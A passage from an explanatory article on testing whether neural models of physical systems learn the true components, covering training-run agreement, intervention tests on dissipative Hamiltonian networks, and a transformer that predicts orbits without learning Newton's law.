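1. In the inner loop, the researcher trains the model and rejects the form if the error stays well above the noise.
2. In the middle loop, the researcher trains on several recordings with different starting points or driving forces, then compares the learned curves. If the friction curve changes shape with the strength of the drive, the form is wrong even if every training error is low.
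3. In the outer loop, the researcher simulates motions under new conditions and compares them with the real ones.

The van der Pol example shows what the middle loop adds. For a = 1, the velocity-only model learns the friction term −μv³, and for a = 2 it learns 3μv − μv³. At v = 1 these are −μ and 2μ, so even the sign differs. Both models fit their own recordings perfectly, but a real friction law can't depend on which recording the model was fitted to.

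The outer loop needs care with chaotic systems, where even an excellent model eventually goes wrong because tiny errors grow. Gonzalez counts a simulation as successful if it stays within 0.2 of the true position for 7.8 units of time, roughly the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. He tests with new starting points and driving forces but stays within the range of positions and velocities in the training data. The new starting points mattered because one model followed the training motion for longer than its rivals but lost this advantage from another starting point.

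Gonzalez proposes trying simple forms first and accepting the first one that passes all three loops. This works only if the correct form is among those he tries. In his experiments he knew the form in advance, so they don't show how often the procedure would find it. The loops also can't check an offset that a rule has fixed. If every model sets the spring force to zero at x = 0, all the recordings will give consistent curves, even if the spring is relaxed somewhere else.

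### Agreement between training runs

One test is to retrain the model from new random weights and compare the components. If the runs fit equally well but their components differ, as many features of sparse autoencoders do, the data and training method don't determine the components. Even if the components agree, they may be wrong, because all the runs may share an error.

For example, Gonzalez trained 100 models on one noisy recording. The 99% confidence interval for their average spring curve was less than 0.0001 wide, but a typical error in the curve was about 0.01, at least 100 times as large. The interval measured only how much the runs varied, and they hardly varied because they were all fitting the same noise. The training error of 0.0011 was below the noise variance of about 0.00125, which suggests that the networks had learned some of the noise.

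Gonzalez then trained ten models on ten versions of the recording, each with fresh noise. The confidence interval widened to 0.003, and the average error was now centred on zero. The laboratory equivalent is to repeat the experiment instead of the training.

Simplifying the learned curve didn't remove the shared error. Gonzalez also trained models that favoured odd curves and converted the results into formulas. One formula for the spring term was −1.04x + 1.02x³, which is close to the true −x + x³ and has no false oscillations. But the formulas from 100 runs on the same recording still had a common bias.

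Repeating the experiment removes only errors that vary from one recording to the next. A force sensor that always reads 0.1 too high would shift the learned curves in every recording.

### Changing one cause

An experimenter can also change one cause in the real system, make the matching change in the model, and compare the two. Sosanya and Greydanus (2022), in *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did this with the friction of a simulated spring. One of their networks learns an energy H that depends on position q and momentum p (mass times velocity). Another learns a dissipation function D. Together they give

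dq/dt = ∂H/∂p + ∂D/∂q,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + ∂D/∂p.

The spring had mass 1, stiffness 1 and friction coefficient 2. After training, Sosanya and Greydanus multiplied D by 0.5 and by 2 to simulate friction coefficients of 1 and 4. The predicted paths were close to the true ones, although the training data contained only a coefficient of 2.

The model's form didn't guarantee this result. Both rows of the next table give the correct motion, dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q − 2p, at the original friction.

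| Energy H | Dissipation D | dq/dt after halving D |
|---|---|---|
| ½q² + ½p² | −p² | p |
| ½q² + ½p² + qp | −½q² − ½p² | p + ½q |

The top row is correct. According to the bottom row, a mass with no momentum at q = 1 would move at a speed of 0.5 if the friction were halved. The original recording can't distinguish the two rows, but the test with new friction coefficients can. Its success is good evidence that training had found something close to the top row.

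Switching off part of a model tests the remaining parts only if there is something to compare the result with. Zhu and colleagues disabled the drag in their model and computed the energy of the resulting motion using the true potential. The energy stayed constant, whereas a wrong learned potential would have made it rise and fall. Computing the energy with the learned potential would not have revealed an error, because the model without drag conserves its own energy however wrong that potential is.

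The same experiment also showed that models with a drag network had learned a small false drag. The training motions had no friction, but these models still lost energy slowly in long simulations. The shorter prediction tests had not revealed the problem, since removing the drag network did not improve their results.

In a laboratory, a change may affect more than the intended cause. Pumping the air out of a chamber removes the drag on a hanging weight, but it also removes the air's buoyancy, a small constant upward force, so the weight settles slightly lower. An analyst who forgot about buoyancy might wrongly conclude that the model's drag contained an offset.

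### Measuring the component directly

The most direct test is to isolate a component and measure it, for instance by holding the body still and measuring the spring's force. This checks the component only in the measured states, and it requires knowing that nothing else acts in those states. In a simulation, researchers can compare the entire learned curve with the true one.

Not every field makes this comparison. Hybrid models combine a scientific formula with a neural network that supplies what the formula leaves out. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) warns that the network may fit all the variation in the data, leaving the formula's parameters with arbitrary values. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that no earlier work had used measures of identifiability to evaluate hybrid models that generate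 data. Developers often limit the network with a penalty instead, but Seabourne and Cicirello point out that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the parts stay separate.

The table shows which tests can detect three of the faults above.

| Test | Offset between drag and potential | Noise learned from one recording | Wrong form that fits one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting more data of the same kind | No | Sometimes | No |
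| Simulating new conditions | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Retraining with new seeds | Yes, unless a rule fixes it | No | No |
| Retraining on new recordings | Yes, unless a rule fixes it | Yes | Yes, if conditions differ |
| Changing the drag | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Measuring the component | Yes | Yes, if precise enough | Yes |

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Testing is harder when a model has no part labelled "force". Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

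F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems.

The team then trained the transformer further to output forces. For the real solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they searched for formulas that matched the predicted forces. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law.

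Non-identifiability could explain part of such a failure. An orbit doesn't determine the scale of the force, because the mass of a light planet cancels out of its acceleration. A planet twice as heavy can follow the same orbit under twice the force. However, in the larger test, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces for each test system. One is enough to fix the scale, and then only the factor 1/r² changes during the orbit.

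They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass. The motion of both bodies then determines both masses, but the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. Given the true masses, positions and velocities, a simple method that predicts each force from the most similar known cases recovered Newton's law in all five samples of the main test. The main problem was therefore that the transformer failed to learn the law, not that information was missing. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the transformer had to infer the masses and velocities from the orbits.

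Accurate orbit predictions can't show that a network uses forces internally, because at least two methods give the same orbit. The network could fit an ellipse to past positions and continue it, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses, or it could compute the force at each moment, as in Newton's mechanics.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board often had the same legal next moves as the real one. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next move, as the network was originally trained to do, but not to count the pieces. The team also tested whether five types of network generalised according to the board. Those that did better on this test also tended to do better on new tasks about the board.

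### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a vector that started out random, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. Even after training, a linear formula could recover only 86% of the variation in the coordinates from these vectors. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't compute the distances it needs to calculate forces.

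The team instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small prediction errors would not build up. These changes improved predictions on a simpler dataset with one planet per system, but the network still didn't represent forces accurately. How accurately it represented them depended on how many past positions it could use. The table shows how much of the variation in the force and the shape of the ellipse a linear formula could recover from the network's activations.

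| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The equation of motion suggests a reason. For a short time step h, the next position is approximately

x(t + h) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − h) + h²a,

where a is the acceleration. With only two positions available, the acceleration is the one missing quantity, and it is proportional to the force. Two positions also determine the ellipse in this dataset, because the sun's pull follows the same law with the same strength in every system. The restriction therefore makes the force easier to use than the ellipse but doesn't rule the ellipse out.

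The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen the one with the less accurate force. The ellipse correctly describes these orbits but would help little if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to handle such situations better, but call this speculation.

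A linear formula that recovers the force from the activations shows that they contain this information, but not that the network uses it to predict the next position. One could test this by changing the part of the activations that represents the force and checking whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

### When only predictions matter

Some people argue that wrong components don't matter if a model predicts well. Gonzalez and Lara themselves suggest black-box networks for users who care mainly about accuracy. An essay in The Transmitter considers a broader argument, that the public funds science for its benefits and would probably accept predictions without understanding, but cites the orbit study as a reason not to give up on understanding so quickly.

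The argument is correct within limits. Wrong components don't matter to someone who needs only the outputs on which prediction-equivalent models agree. For example, a company that forecasts the motion of an existing machine, under the conditions in which it recorded the data, has no practical reason to separate drag from the spring force. Requiring a particular mechanism can even reduce accuracy, as it did for the network restricted to two positions.

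Many people who want only predictions want them for situations that the data don't cover. An engineer choosing a new lubricant needs to predict the motion with less friction, which requires the correct drag. Someone who has recorded only the slow return of a body in oil may want to predict its motion after a release from rest. Models that agree on all the recorded data can give different predictions in these situations.

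It therefore helps to list the intended uses before choosing a test. An engineer who only wants to replace the spring with one that is twice as stiff and relaxed at the same position can add the extra force to the whole model without knowing the offset. To predict what happens when the air is removed, the engineer needs to know the offset, and more recordings in the same air won't determine it.

The correct components of a new system may be unknown. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa argues that if a model succeeds on systems people understand, they have more reason to trust it on systems they don't. That is reasonable if both kinds of system satisfy the model's assumptions. For example, a method that sets drag to zero when an object is at rest assumes that the air is still.
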